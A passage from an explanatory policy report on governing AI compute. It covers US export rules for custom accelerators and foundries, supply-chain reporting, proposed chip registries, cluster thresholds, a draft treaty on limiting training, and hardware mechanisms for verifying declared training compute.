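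By contrast, 3A090.a plainly covers Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200's 16-bit speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January, though the published rule doesn't mention the fee.

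Officials used to presume that they should refuse licence applications. Under the rule, they now review an application case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bureau names the H200 and MI325X as examples in its explanation, but the amended regulation contains only the two limits. Several custom chips are also below both limits, according to their designers' published specifications.

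| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,700 | 2,900 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,100 | 4,900 | Yes |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,700 | 1,600 | Yes |
| Google Ironwood | 36,900 | 7,400 | No |

An application for Ironwood would still face a presumption of refusal. A Trainium3 application would pass the technical test but probably fail the other conditions, which are written for designers that sell their chips.

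The most important of these is a cap on volume. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product that customers in the United States have received for use there. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips, so if renting doesn't count as shipping to a customer, its cap for those chips would be zero.

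TPUs are harder to classify. Broadcom sells them to Google, which uses them largely in the United States, so Broadcom could argue that Google is the customer and that its v6e deliveries to Google count towards the cap. But the rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. A chip sold to a single buyer hardly fits that description, though the condition doesn't appear in the amended regulation.

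The applicant must also certify that:

- exports won't delay orders from American customers or divert foundry capacity from them
- the chips are not for military use
- the recipient checks its customers and has adequate physical security
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample of each shipment in the United States to confirm the specifications.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip that met both limits would still face the presumption of refusal if it were shipped to China directly from a packager in Taiwan or a warehouse in Malaysia. The same presumption applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

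### What a foundry has to find out

A foundry often can't tell whether a customer's chip falls under 3A090. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. Another company may also package the dies, so a customer could order a modest die, declare a low speed, and have the packager join several of them into one fast accelerator.

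Since October 2023, the bureau had told foundries to look into orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. The foundry rule of January 2025 therefore starts from the opposite assumption and treats every advanced logic chip as a data-centre chip in 3A090.a until someone shows otherwise. A foundry or packager that wants to ship such a chip goes through these steps:

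1. It checks how the chip was made. The presumption applies to logic chips from a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and to any with non-planar transistors. A foundry knows this about every chip it makes.
2. It checks who designed the chip. If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the foundry may accept its datasheet or other statement that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits.
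3. Without such a statement, it checks who packages the chip. The foundry, if it does the packaging itself outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, may attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packager may do the same. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
4. If neither route works, it has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a item and follow the licence rules for one.

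The foundry or packager estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At an illustrative density of 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die has 25 billion transistors and passes. A package with two such dies has 50 billion and fails. The estimate may be well above the true number, so in borderline cases the company can use the design file for a more accurate count.

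The approved designers are 33 companies that US agencies had vetted, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. OpenAI is not on the original list, but Broadcom, its chip's design partner, is. If Broadcom counts as the designer, Broadcom's statement is enough. The rule adds definitions for foundries and packagers but none for "designer", which leaves a gap for chips whose owner sets the architecture while another firm does the layout.

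Being on the list doesn't exempt a TPU from the controls. If Google described Ironwood accurately, it would report a TPP of 36,900, which confirms that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. The packager route doesn't exempt a large accelerator either, because such a chip has HBM and far more than 30 billion transistors. For AI accelerators, the steps mainly catch customers who describe a fast chip as a slow one.

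Authorised designers are companies the United States has not vetted individually. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a partner country specified in the rule, must not have a parent company in an arms-embargoed country, and must agree to supply information that the foundry passes to the bureau. Alchip, one of Amazon's design partners, is headquartered in Taiwan and is not on the approved list, so it would fit this category.

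Every quarter, the foundry reports the authorised designer's name and address, the products and the number of chips it sold to that designer. It also submits a questionnaire about the customer, with questions including whether the company lacks a website, whether the order is too big for a company of its size, and whether it has refused to say who will use the chips.

The reports could give the US government a count of some custom chips directly from the foundries. But they leave out chips made for approved designers, which run the largest custom programmes. For example, TSMC would have to report an order from Alchip, but not a much larger one from Broadcom for Google. The rule's introduction says foundries must also keep checking approved designers and report the results, but the reporting section covers only authorised designers.

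The 24 approved packagers include TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Samsung and Intel. If Google moves the packaging of later TPUs to Intel, as the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects, it would still be using an approved packager. Foxconn, which Broadcom lists among its assembly and test contractors, is not on the approved list.

### Dies ordered by Sophgo

The foundry rule followed the discovery of a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI accelerator. TSMC has not been allowed to make advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found the die. Reuters reported that it matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo.

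Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Huawei said it had not used TSMC to make chips since the 2020 restrictions. The public record doesn't show how the dies got from one company to the other. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its Entity List, which bars companies from receiving US-controlled goods without a licence. Sophgo was one of 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore, added in a rule connected with the foundry rule.

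TSMC couldn't have determined from the die where it would end up. A large logic die for Sophgo and one for a TPU can come from the same production process, and both customers can describe theirs as an ASIC. Whether an order is legal depends only on who the customer is and what it does with the dies. Under the foundry rule, TSMC could not rely on Sophgo's description of its chip, because a designer headquartered in China can be neither approved nor authorised. If the finished chip had HBM and 30 billion transistors or more, TSMC would have to treat it as a 3A090.a item and obtain a licence.

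The same check is weaker when a trusted design partner places the order, because the foundry's customer is then Broadcom or Marvell rather than the company that will own the chips. The approved partner has to keep records of its application and allow US officials to inspect its premises, but it doesn't have to send the foundry a questionnaire about each of its own customers, so the rule depends on how well the partner checks them.

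### Whether the foundry rule is still in force

The foundry rule was probably still in force in 2026, although some of the rules around it were not. The Commerce Department issued it together with the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export 3A090.a chips to any country, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains. In February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the foundry rule's licence requirements for 3A090.

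In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not withdraw the foundry rule. The January 2026 policy on the H200 cites the definition of TPP as "Technical Note 2", the number it has in the foundry rule's version of 3A090. This suggests that the amended entry was still part of the regulations a year later, but it doesn't prove that every part of the rule was in use.

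The end of the AI Diffusion rule probably makes the presumption less important for shipments between friendly countries. The foundry rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement, so if shipping a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia no longer requires a licence, classifying it as a 3A090.a item has little practical effect on that shipment. The presumption still decides whether the foundry may ship the chips to China.

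Since 13 April 2026, authorised designers have had to apply for approved status, and they lose their authorised status 180 days after applying. A company that applied on the 13 April deadline would lose it on 10 October 2026, unless the bureau had approved its application or changed the dates.

### Chips that never need a licence

The export rules create no record of many of the chips that matter most for training thresholds. When Google installs TPUs in an American data centre, it isn't exporting them, so it doesn't need a licence. The foundry's quarterly reports also leave them out, because their designers are approved. An authority that relied on export licences to count accelerators would miss most of the chips that a designer uses in its own country.

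Coverage under 3A090 also doesn't depend on how a chip is used. An Ironwood has the same TPP whether it trains a frontier model, answers search queries or sits unused. The licence requirement for shipping a chip doesn't by itself cover renting either, because a foreign developer that uses TPUs in an American data centre over the internet receives no chip.

The January 2026 policy does more to track use, but only for chips that go to China. The applicant has to list any remote users it expects the recipient to serve in China, Russia and six other places. If the recipient rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the parameters of models trained on them won't go to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission. None of the conditions requires anyone to report a number of operations, so even a complete licence file wouldn't show whether a model had passed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The chip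 registries that have been proposed would record more owners and transfers than these licences do.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a bill that would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to check the chips' location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The act would bind companies only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

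As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on covered chips before anyone exports them or moves them between or within foreign countries. The licence holder would have to tell the bureau if it learned that a chip was somewhere other than its authorised location, that someone else had obtained it, or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also study further security measures and could later require them.

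The bill defines covered chips by their export classifications, including 3A090, so it would apply to custom accelerators as well as Nvidia's GPUs. Each designer would need a mechanism that worked on its own hardware. Nvidia could develop one for chips it sells to thousands of customers, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft would each have to develop one for a chip that few outsiders handle. The cost per exported chip could be much higher for a company that exports only to its own foreign data centres.

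The requirement would apply even if the exporter owned the data centre. Google, for example, exports TPUs when it ships them from the United States to its own site in Finland. The requirement would not cover TPUs that Google installs in Iowa. The location check would show only where a chip is, whereas on-chip metering would measure how much it computes.

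## Who could report custom chips and the clusters built from them?

Packagers have the best count of finished accelerators, and cluster operators have the best record of how much their chips computed. To check a developer's compute figure, an authority would therefore need reports from at least two points in the supply chain. The four laws with a training-compute threshold don't require such reports from chip suppliers or cloud companies.

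The table below shows how one million Ironwood TPUs would appear in the records of seven kinds of firm. The electricity figure uses the earlier estimate of 1,700 watts per chip.

| Reporter | Main firms | Record for one million Ironwoods | What the firm may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | TSMC, Samsung | Just over 2 million compute dies | Final owner; speed of the finished chip |
| Packager | TSMC, with Intel joining | 1 million finished chips | Final owner |
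| HBM maker | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Just over 8 million memory stacks | Which chips the stacks went into |
| Design partner | Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek, Alchip | 1 million chips sold | What the chips compute |
| Chip owner | Five American companies own about 70% of AI compute | 1 million chips received | What a tenant computes |
| Data-centre operator | Many | About 1.7 gigawatts of demand | Make and number of a tenant's chips |
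| Cloud provider | A few large firms, many small ones | Chip-hours for each customer | Which model the customer trained |

An authority that added these records together would count the same chips several times. Broadcom would report selling a million chips, Google would report receiving the same million, and a developer that rents some of them might report those again. Epoch AI avoids this in its estimates by assigning TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon, and none to Broadcom, Marvell or Alchip.

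The firms would also report the same chip at different times. Epoch AI assumes that processor dies leave the foundry about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before the sale. While a fleet is growing, the packager's quarterly total would therefore exceed the owner's even if nobody had lost or diverted a chip. A unique number for each finished chip would solve both problems, because every firm could then update the same entry.

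### Foundries, packagers and memory makers

TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. A reporting requirement for TSMC alone would cover most custom accelerators, but most of its advanced wafers become other products. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. An authority would have to distinguish the accelerators from phone and computer processors.

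TSMC also can't always tell whom a customer is acting for. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC would have recorded those orders under the front companies' names rather than Huawei's.

Packaging records need much less sorting to identify AI accelerators. The same four designers accounted for more than 90% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the process that joins processor dies and HBM, so nearly everything on those lines is an AI accelerator. That share doesn't show how many accelerators are packaged in other ways, but Epoch AI describes CoWoS in its methodology as used for "virtually all high-end AI accelerators". TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts' year-end estimates, which a reporting duty would replace with a count.

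CoWoS is losing its near-monopoly, though, mainly because of a custom chip. Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, reported in July that Google had chosen Intel's EMIB-T process for its next TPU. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, writes that Google has reportedly booked Intel to package that many in 2028. James adds that TSMC's lines are sold out through 2027 and that Intel is the only credible second source.

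Sources differ on how firm the order is. By late August, *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* (Liu, 2026) treated the TPU's move to Intel as confirmed. Intel has said only that a first customer has finished a design for EMIB-T, and udn's *英特爾先進封裝設計定案 傳聯發科操刀的Google第九代TPU率先採用* presents the link to Google as outside speculation. If the reports are right, a reporting rule that named CoWoS would miss these TPUs, while one that applied to any packaging of logic dies with HBM would cover them and still need reports from only a handful of firms.

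HBM comes from even fewer companies. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* puts SK hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% (the total is 101% because of rounding). Shaik (2026), in *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026*, attributes the Samsung figure to Counterpoint Research. The Chinese memory maker CXMT may become a fourth supplier. It already has 7% of the wider DRAM market, and an analyst quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) is watching how much of its stock-market proceeds it will spend on HBM capacity.

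Memory sales are a poor measure of computing power, however. Ironwood uses eight stacks and the H100 five, so 8 million stacks could go into a million Ironwoods, worth 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or into 1.6 million H100s. Chip designers also buy HBM ahead of need, so a stack sold in one quarter may still be in a warehouse the next. Memory makers' reports would be most useful as a check on the packagers. If the makers shipped far more HBM than known accelerators would use, someone might be packaging accelerators without reporting them.

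Some designs don't use HBM. Cerebras builds a processor the size of a whole wafer and puts the memory on the wafer, so it needs neither HBM nor the packaging that attaches it. Groq's first chips also kept their working data in memory on the processor die. Tenstorrent uses the kind of memory found in graphics cards, and Meta's 2024 MTIA chip uses a type common in phones and laptops.

Cerebras matters most for training thresholds, because customers have trained language models on its systems. Groq's technology is mainly for inference. According to AIMultiple, the Groq 3 LPU, which grew out of a licensing deal between Nvidia and Groq, is a dedicated inference chip made by Samsung. Inference chips could still add to training compute by generating training data. Packaging and HBM are therefore good places to count today's accelerators, but a law shouldn't define an accelerator by either.

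### Design partners, owners and data-centre operators

A design partner can report a custom chip's speed, sales and buyer, but an authority would need figures from both Broadcom and MediaTek to count eighth-generation TPUs.

The number of chip designers is also growing faster than the number of manufacturers. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) reports that DeepSeek is working on its own chips and that Anthropic is in talks with Samsung about one. Both would compete with other designers for the same foundries, packaging and memory. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Axios that a company starting a design now won't have a chip for three years. A reporting duty on manufacturers would cover new designers without regulators having to keep updating a list of them.

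Ownership used to be a good guide to who controlled a custom chip, because Google and Amazon kept theirs. Under Anthropic's leases, the owner may be a financing company that never handles the hardware. If that company, Broadcom and Anthropic each reported the same TPUs, the chips would be counted three times. A report from the financing company alone would give the right number of chips but not how they were used.

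A data-centre operator may know even less if its tenants bring their own servers. It can meter their electricity, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The operator can more usefully confirm that a declared cluster exists and that its power use fits the declared number of chips.

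### Proposals for a chip registry

A chip registry would connect these partial records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a report led by three Cambridge institutes, OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests an international registry with regular audits. As Flaherty describes it in *Call to tag and track high end AI chips*, producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip could carry a unique identifier.

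For a TPU, the packager could create the entry by recording the chip's identifier and rated speed. Broadcom and Google would then both confirm the sale, because a seller acting alone could claim to have delivered chips that it had kept. Google would add the data centre and update the entry if it sold, leased or scrapped the chip. A printed serial number would be enough to start with, although someone could remove or copy it. A cryptographic key built into the chip would be harder to forge.

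The registry also needs to define which chips it covers. It could use TPP, the export-control measure, which works for chips from any maker. A limit of 4,800, the level at which a chip falls into the strictest US export class, would include the H100, Trainium2, the TPU v6e and Ironwood. It would also include some gaming GPUs, so regulators might want to exempt small consumer purchases. Otherwise, the registry would collect many private buyers' names for little benefit.

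*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, April 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, says the US government could run a national registry more easily than an international one. Manufacturers would register high-end chips with the Bureau of Industry and Security, and owners would report transfers.

Convergence Analysis thought the bureau would need to work with only two or three American vendors. Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, and most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them.

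The market has changed since then, and the 95% figure was never a share of all computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia and AMD together provided about 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share of revenue is higher. AIMultiple cites a Morgan Stanley estimate from March 2026 that gives Nvidia about 85% of AI processor revenue, custom chips more than 10% and AMD less than 5%. Custom chips have a smaller share of revenue partly because Google pays less for each unit of computing power than Nvidia's customers do. A registry limited to Nvidia and AMD would therefore miss a larger share of computing power than of revenue.

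Google has also started to sell TPUs, and Anthropic is buying and leasing them. This makes transfer reports more useful for TPUs than they were in 2024. But most custom chips still stay with the company that ordered them, and transfer reports don't cover changes in who uses a chip that stays in place. To track those changes, the registry would need a separate record of large rentals or a link to the cloud companies' own data.

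Including custom chips would add perhaps ten companies to the two or three that Convergence Analysis had in mind, which is still a small number for a regulator. Transfers abroad would be harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found no precedent for a US rule that makes two foreign companies report a sale between them, and expected allies to resist one. The problem is smaller for many TPUs because Broadcom, Google and Anthropic are all American companies, even though Broadcom's products mostly change hands in Malaysia.

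### Objections to a registry

Convergence Analysis expects a registry to do little harm to innovation because it would not restrict anyone. The government would still have to pay for it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security was already short of money in 2024. Registration could cost less per chip for custom accelerators than for GPUs, since a few buyers take hundreds of thousands of units at a time. Some companies may object less to the paperwork than to making it easier for the government to limit how much compute a company may own.

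Trade secrets are a bigger concern for custom chips. A leak from the registry would show competitors how many TPUs Google has, a number it doesn't publish. The Cambridge-led report notes the risk of leaks and recommends that regulators protect privacy. Regulators could keep individual entries confidential and publish only national totals. The registry could also omit design details, since a chip's TPP is enough to estimate its computing power.

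The report's researchers also warn that a registry could create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips". Custom accelerators are probably less attractive to smugglers than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer buyers have the software and networking to use them. The allegation about Huawei points to a different weakness, which is that a registry of finished chips would not record bare dies diverted before packaging.

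An authority could look for missing dies by comparing the foundry's count with the packager's. Some dies fail during packaging, so the counts never match exactly. If the authority knew the failure rate only to within five percentage points, a batch of 2 million Ironwood dies could be short by 100,000 without raising suspicion. Those dies would be enough for 50,000 chips, or more than five full pods. To detect a diversion of that size, the authority would need a serial number on each die and a record of each failure.

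### The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second

A government that mainly wants to find frontier training could ask for reports on large clusters instead of every chip. Executive Order 14110 did this until its revocation, with thresholds of 10²⁰ operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included developers with their own chips, although Ansari describes the
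 requirement as a duty on cloud companies.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same networking-speed and computing-capacity thresholds. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, defines a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected by data center networking" above that speed, with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of at least 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster. The bill would have required cluster operators to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no cluster rule.

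The definition doesn't state a number format, so the number of chips it takes to reach the threshold depends on which rating one uses:

| Chip | Chips needed at the 16-bit rating | Chips needed at the 8-bit rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 150,000 | 77,000 |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | 43,300 | 21,700 |

"Theoretical maximum" suggests using the speed of the fastest format, which is 8-bit for these chips, and might even mean using the sparse ratings that some manufacturers advertise. At the highest figure Amazon has published for Trainium2, about 19,000 chips would reach the threshold. A cluster of 50,000 could therefore be above or below it, depending on which published rating is used. Stating the limit in TPP would remove most of this ambiguity.

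The cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was also high compared with the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A full Ironwood pod performs 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 8 bits, less than half the cluster threshold. At 40% utilisation, it could train a model past 10²⁶ operations in about 68 days. The order would have required the developer to report the model, but nobody would have had to report the pod. To cover every machine capable of such a run within three months, the cluster threshold would need to be about a third of 10²⁰ operations per second.

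### Do a TPU pod's links count as data-centre networking?

The chips in a TPU pod exchange data over Google's own links, called the inter-chip interconnect, which connect chips without passing through an ordinary network switch. According to Google's launch announcement, each Ironwood chip has 1.2 terabytes per second of this bandwidth, or about 9,600 gigabits per second. The links are clearly fast enough, but it is uncertain whether they count as "data center networking".

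An operator could argue that the links within a pod are the internal wiring of one large computer, and that the wording on networking refers to the switches and cables between servers. The definition supports this argument because it describes a set of machines and the network between them. But a pod fills many racks, and its links let thousands of processors train one model together. That seems to be what the drafters cared about, so a regulator would probably count them. The same question arises for the links inside Nvidia's rack-scale systems, so it isn't specific to custom chips.

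Whether a pod's own links count rarely matters for present pods. It would take two and a third Ironwood pods to reach the threshold, and servers in different pods also communicate over an ordinary data-centre network. If that network is faster than 100 gigabits per second, the whole group is a cluster even if the pods' own links don't count. The question would matter if an operator kept its ordinary network slow and relied on custom links, or if one pod became large enough to cross the threshold alone. Because the order was revoked and the bill was vetoed, no court is likely to settle the question, but a new law could do so by covering any connection that lets chips train a model together.

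### Cloud companies and developers with their own chips

Cloud companies could report how much computing their customers actually do, which neither a registry nor a cluster rule would record. They already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can probably use this information to estimate a customer's compute and recognise large-scale training without seeing the customer's code or data. These records would not show what data the customer trained on or which safety tests it ran.

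Custom chips make some of this reporting easier. Amazon designed the Trainium chips it rents to Anthropic, so it knows their true speed in every number format, whereas a provider that rents out Nvidia's GPUs has to rely on Nvidia's figures.

Executive Order 14110 would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but not domestic ones, and report any that trained a very large model. Heim and colleagues recommend extending these requirements to domestic customers above a high compute threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares such reporting with controls on physical chips. An exporter can't see where a chip goes after the first sale, but a cloud company can see how much computing a customer does and can cut off access at any time.

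A customer can stay below a provider's reporting threshold by dividing the work among several providers, and a developer that uses several kinds of chip may do this unintentionally. In the earlier example of a model trained on H100s, Trainium2 chips and TPUs, each kind performed between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer had rented each kind from a different company, no provider would have seen more than 10²⁶ operations, although the model's total was above that.

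Heim and Egan propose that providers share information about customers who are approaching the threshold. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. In the example, a warning level of 10²⁵ operations would put the developer on all three lists. The regulator would still have to find out whether the three jobs were training one model or three separate ones.

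When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, there is no outside customer and perhaps no bill. Heim and colleagues propose treating internal use like a sale, so that a company could not escape the rules by supplying itself. Google certainly tracks which teams use its chips, but it would then supply both its compute figure as a developer and the record meant to check it. When a developer rents chips, the two figures come from different companies, though not always independent ones, since Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

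Leased chips can leave even less of an outside record. The financing company knows what it leased and the building's operator knows the power use, but only the company running the cluster knows the chip-hours. If Anthropic runs it, only the developer has that record, as with Google's own TPUs. Ansari notes more generally that cloud records don't cover chips on a developer's own premises. A law could cover all three arrangements by placing the reporting duty on whoever controls access to the cluster, whether or not that company sells cloud services.

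### Treaty limits in H100-equivalents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty with a much lower cluster limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop development towards superintelligence. They accept that the political will for this doesn't exist today.

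According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the current draft would require training runs above 10²² operations to be monitored, ban further training of existing models above 10²³, and ban all training above 10²⁴. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. At 16-bit ratings, the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about 6,300 times higher.

*Article II*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers custom chips as well as Nvidia's. Its definition of AI chips expressly includes TPUs and other accelerators, and one of its examples of a covered cluster is a pod of 32 v6e chips. It defines an H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,840 and adds up the TPP of all the chips in a cluster. Seven Ironwoods would exceed the limit, as would 13 Trainium3s, 18 v6e TPUs or 24 Trainium2s.

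The draft also avoids the problem with the pod's links. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. A TPU pod meets the first and third conditions regardless of what its links are called.

The drafters chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, even with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation. They also wanted to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025. In their notes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they admit that small clusters would be hard to find. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are difficult to hide, and intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000, which is less than half an Ironwood pod. Clusters with fewer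 than 100 H100-equivalents may be quite difficult to find.

For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reports and whistleblowers. Under the draft, they would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor chip sales above one H100-equivalent. The draft doesn't require a registry of every chip, because the drafters expect few unaccounted-for chips outside the covered clusters. If the limit applies to each chip, sales of Trainium2 and the TPU v6e would go unmonitored, since both are below one H100-equivalent. If it applies to the whole sale, a sale of two of either chip would exceed it.

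## Can declared compute be checked on any make of chip?

An auditor can roughly check a developer's compute figure on any make of chip from training records, electricity use and the number of chips. Counting the operations directly would be more precise, but it needs tamper-resistant hardware that exists only as designs. Each chip designer would also have to adapt that hardware to its own products.

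Regulators have so far relied on developers' own compute figures. In an April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, Ansari found that neither the EU's AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 had established an independent technical way to verify reported compute.

Ansari groups the mechanisms by purpose and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. Ansari based the ratings on a reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of engineers. The table below lists the mechanisms most useful for checking a compute figure, starting with those that depend most on the chip's design. That order is an inference from how each mechanism works.

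| Mechanism | What it can show | What a new make of chip requires | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip metering | Operations performed | New circuits or firmware in the chip | Requires R&D |
| Signed statements from a secure mode on the chip | Facts about the job, such as its total compute | A secure mode that covers the whole cluster | Requires R&D |
| Recomputing samples of the training | Whether the recorded steps produce the recorded model | Software that reproduces or tolerates the chip's rounding | Requires R&D |
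| Workload classification | Whether a job looks like training | Probably new example data | Deployable with cooperative operators |
| Power monitoring | Rough level of activity | The chip's power use | Deployable for coarse detection |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours per customer | The chip's rated speed | Currently deployable |
| Physical inspection | Which machines are present | Inspectors who can recognise the chip | Currently deployable |

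The mechanisms that come closest to counting operations are the least ready for use. Those available now work with any make of chip, but they measure chip-hours or electricity, which someone has to convert into operations.

### Counting operations on the chip

A chip's matrix units do most of the arithmetic in training. On Nvidia's GPUs, one instruction can multiply two 16-by-16 matrices, as Badash, Boneh and colleagues explain in *Hawkeye* (2026). That takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,200 operations. An auditor can therefore calculate the number of operations by multiplying the count of such instructions by the operations in each. Another designer's matrix unit may work on blocks of a different size, so the auditor needs to know how many operations one count represents on each chip.

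The cheapest form of on-chip metering would use counters that chips already have. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. They are there for debugging, not for convincing an outsider. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the readings. The tamper-resistant readout that a regulator would need does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

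A chip could make its readings trustworthy by signing them with a secret key that the operator can't extract. The H100 has some of the parts for this, because Nvidia fuses keys into each GPU at manufacture and the GPU checks that its firmware is genuine. Google might have to add more, because *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on private training, describes TPUs as lacking privilege-based isolation, which is hardware that reserves certain functions for trusted software. Without it, the software that runs a training job might also be able to alter the counters. Amazon and OpenAI would also have to show that their chips have a protected counter or add one, and OpenAI would need Broadcom to include it in the chip's layout.

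A second design, by the researcher Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The large number of blocks provides redundancy, but all of them are physically exposed. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room to protect the block itself from attack. Google couldn't add such blocks to the TPUs it already has. It would have to decide where to put them in a new TPU and have Broadcom or MediaTek lay them out.

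The third design puts a "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All instructions and data for the accelerator pass through this processor, which can add up the operations, avoid counting the same work twice and sign the total. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure.

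Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator down. On an Ironwood TPU, it would have to keep up with 1.2 terabytes per second of traffic on the links to other chips. Its proposers recommend open-source security designs, so Google, Amazon and OpenAI could all use the same processor. But each company would have to connect it to a different chip, with its own instructions and links.

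Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules where operators cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements. An estimate in the survey is that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and chips with them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. A company that designs chips for its own data centres might be faster, because it doesn't have to persuade customers to replace theirs.

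### Timing tests on Nvidia GPUs

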